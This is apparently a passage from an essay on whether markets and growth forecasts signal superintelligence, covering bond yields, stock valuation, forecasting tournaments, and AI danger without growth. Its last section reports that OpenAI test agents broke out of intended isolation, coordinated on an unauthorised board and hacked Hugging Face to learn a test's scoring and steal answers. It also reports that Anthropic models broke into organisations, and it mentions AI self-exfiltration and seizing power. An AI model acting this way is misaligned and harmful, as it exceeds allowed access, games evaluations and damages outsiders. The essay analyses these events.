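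A more plausible explanation is that good news about AI could lower bond yields by leading investors to expect more growth. Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending on pensions and health care. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. In Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, which complicates this explanation.

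Christensen and Rudebusch found that each of their four estimates of the long-run interest rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases in the first half of this decade. The rise in the rate since 2020 therefore doesn't seem to be the market's response to AI, and they call its cause a puzzle. If researchers can't tell whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields, we can't learn much from today's yields about when superintelligence will arrive.

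### Share prices and bets on doom

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Expected growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate investors use to value those profits today. In the simplest case, a share's price is its yearly dividend divided by r − g, where r is that interest rate and g is the growth rate of dividends. With Chow and colleagues' numbers, r − g is 1 percent whether the economy grows by 1 percent or 30 percent, so the whole stock market would be worth 100 times its yearly dividends in both cases. Under other assumptions, prices can rise or fall, and the risk of extinction pushes them down.

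The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make forecasts that others can invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that the investment advice he gets from them is mostly bullish, such as buying Nvidia shares or options that pay off if the whole market soars. Both the worried and the optimists expect AI to become enormously powerful. The two groups disagree about the chance of human extinction, but a bet on extinction can't pay out because nobody would be alive to collect.

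The Business Times uses the same reasoning to explain why people would buy shares in Anthropic, whose founders warn of catastrophe. Buyers may get rich if the warnings are exaggerated, and the money won't matter if they are right. So a high share price isn't evidence that investors think AI is safe.

Company spending suggests higher growth expectations than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter argue that the technology giants' investment makes sense only if they expect high GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. But The National reports that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, fell 5.5 percent in one day in November, as investors feared limits on building data centres and were already asking when AI spending would pay off. The article also notes that the dotcom crash did not stop the internet from spreading through almost every industry.

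A crash could still delay superintelligence. AI companies need outside money to buy chips, and they may not get it if investors lose patience before customers start spending enough. This funding risk is a better reason than low GDP growth in itself to think superintelligence could be delayed.

### Different starting points

Even people who study the same evidence for months tend to keep their views on AI and growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave it a 5 percent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent. Participants read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By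 the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent, and the AI experts' median was still 25 percent.

The institute then asked 22 people with opposing views to study each other's arguments for 20 to 80 hours over two months, until they could summarise them to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

The essay's author is a sceptic who took part in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the same magazine, Asterisk, and thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to change anyone's mind. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces growth above 20 percent under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so each side can accept the model and keep its forecast. People therefore rely on beliefs they formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence that has nothing to do with AI.

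Two people can respond rationally to the same evidence and still end up far apart if they start with different probabilities. Suppose new evidence is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who initially gave explosive growth a 25 percent chance should move to 50 percent. Someone who gave it a 2.5 percent chance should move only to about 7 percent, and would need evidence with a ratio of 39 to 1, rather than 3 to 1, to reach 50 percent.

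Both starting points are defensible. Growth in rich countries stayed near 2 percent a year through electrification and computers, which is a good reason to doubt that the next invention will be different. But Chow and colleagues note that growth rose roughly tenfold with the Industrial Revolution, so the longer record includes at least one such jump. Moll thinks technologists generalise too much from their own industry, and in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) compares them to industry insiders who made the same mistake during Germany's gas crisis of 2022.

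AI Frontiers offers more hope of settling the matter, because it traces the gap between forecasts to three specific assumptions, each with predictions that people can already test. This is compatible with the Asterisk essay, since a testable disagreement can still last until the results are strong enough. The tournament also asked about growth before 2100, which nothing participants could have read in two months would have settled, though they might have converged on a question about 2028.

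### Danger without growth

Moll and Imas forecast moderate economic growth even though they accept that AI's capabilities are exploding. Their forecast therefore gives no reason to worry less about what highly capable AI might do, and they don't claim that it does.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July caused no visible change in GDP. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own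 agents were probably responsible.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. These incidents were far from catastrophic, and the agents at Hugging Face had a narrow goal that came from the test. But the incidents show that AI can harm outsiders before a company has sold it.

Some dangers depend on many people using AI. Mass unemployment would require employers to replace a lot of workers with AI. Companies, armies and governments could also gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that people could no longer take them back. Slow adoption delays these harms, and economic statistics should give some warning of them, because AI that did that much of a country's work would show up in output.

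Other dangers need only one very capable system with access to enough computers. It might shut down a power grid, help somebody design a pathogen, or copy itself out of the company that built it. A pathogen would spread just as fast in a country where few firms had bought AI. Productivity figures can't be used to foresee this kind of harm, and if the most worried forecasters are right, the figures would also come too late. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project fears that humanity could lose control of its future within three to 12 months, according to The Business Times, and statisticians would publish only one to four quarters of GDP figures in that time.

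Slow adoption makes some of these attacks harder. An AI that tried to seize power today would depend on people to run power stations and make chips, whereas in a fully automated economy it might not. But slow adoption weakens defences. A few attackers can do serious damage with a new model, while protecting a country requires thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies to update their systems. The Business Times calls organisations "woefully unprepared" for the recent rise in attacks by AI agents.

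AI's danger can also slow economic growth. Fortune suggests that the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already damaged trust and might by themselves slow adoption. A firm that refuses to give an agent its passwords gives up some productivity, which makes AI look less useful in the statistics.

Smith doubts that the danger depends on an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years at its present steady pace, and thinks this could be as dangerous as a sudden leap. He also thinks if an explosion is possible, slowing progress by half would only postpone it, for example from 2032 to 2037, and safety research could never keep up once the explosion began. Safety research might keep up with steady progress, so he thinks a slowdown is most useful if there is no explosion.

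He is right that steady progress can be dangerous, since the Hugging Face attack happened without an explosion. But he underrates how valuable five extra years would be if people used them to learn how to control AI before an explosion started. Speed also affects how well people can respond to accidents. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. In nine days, AI software that doubles in quality every 12 months improves by less than 2 percent, while software that doubles every 16 days, as it eventually does in the research model's fastest case, improves by nearly 50 percent.
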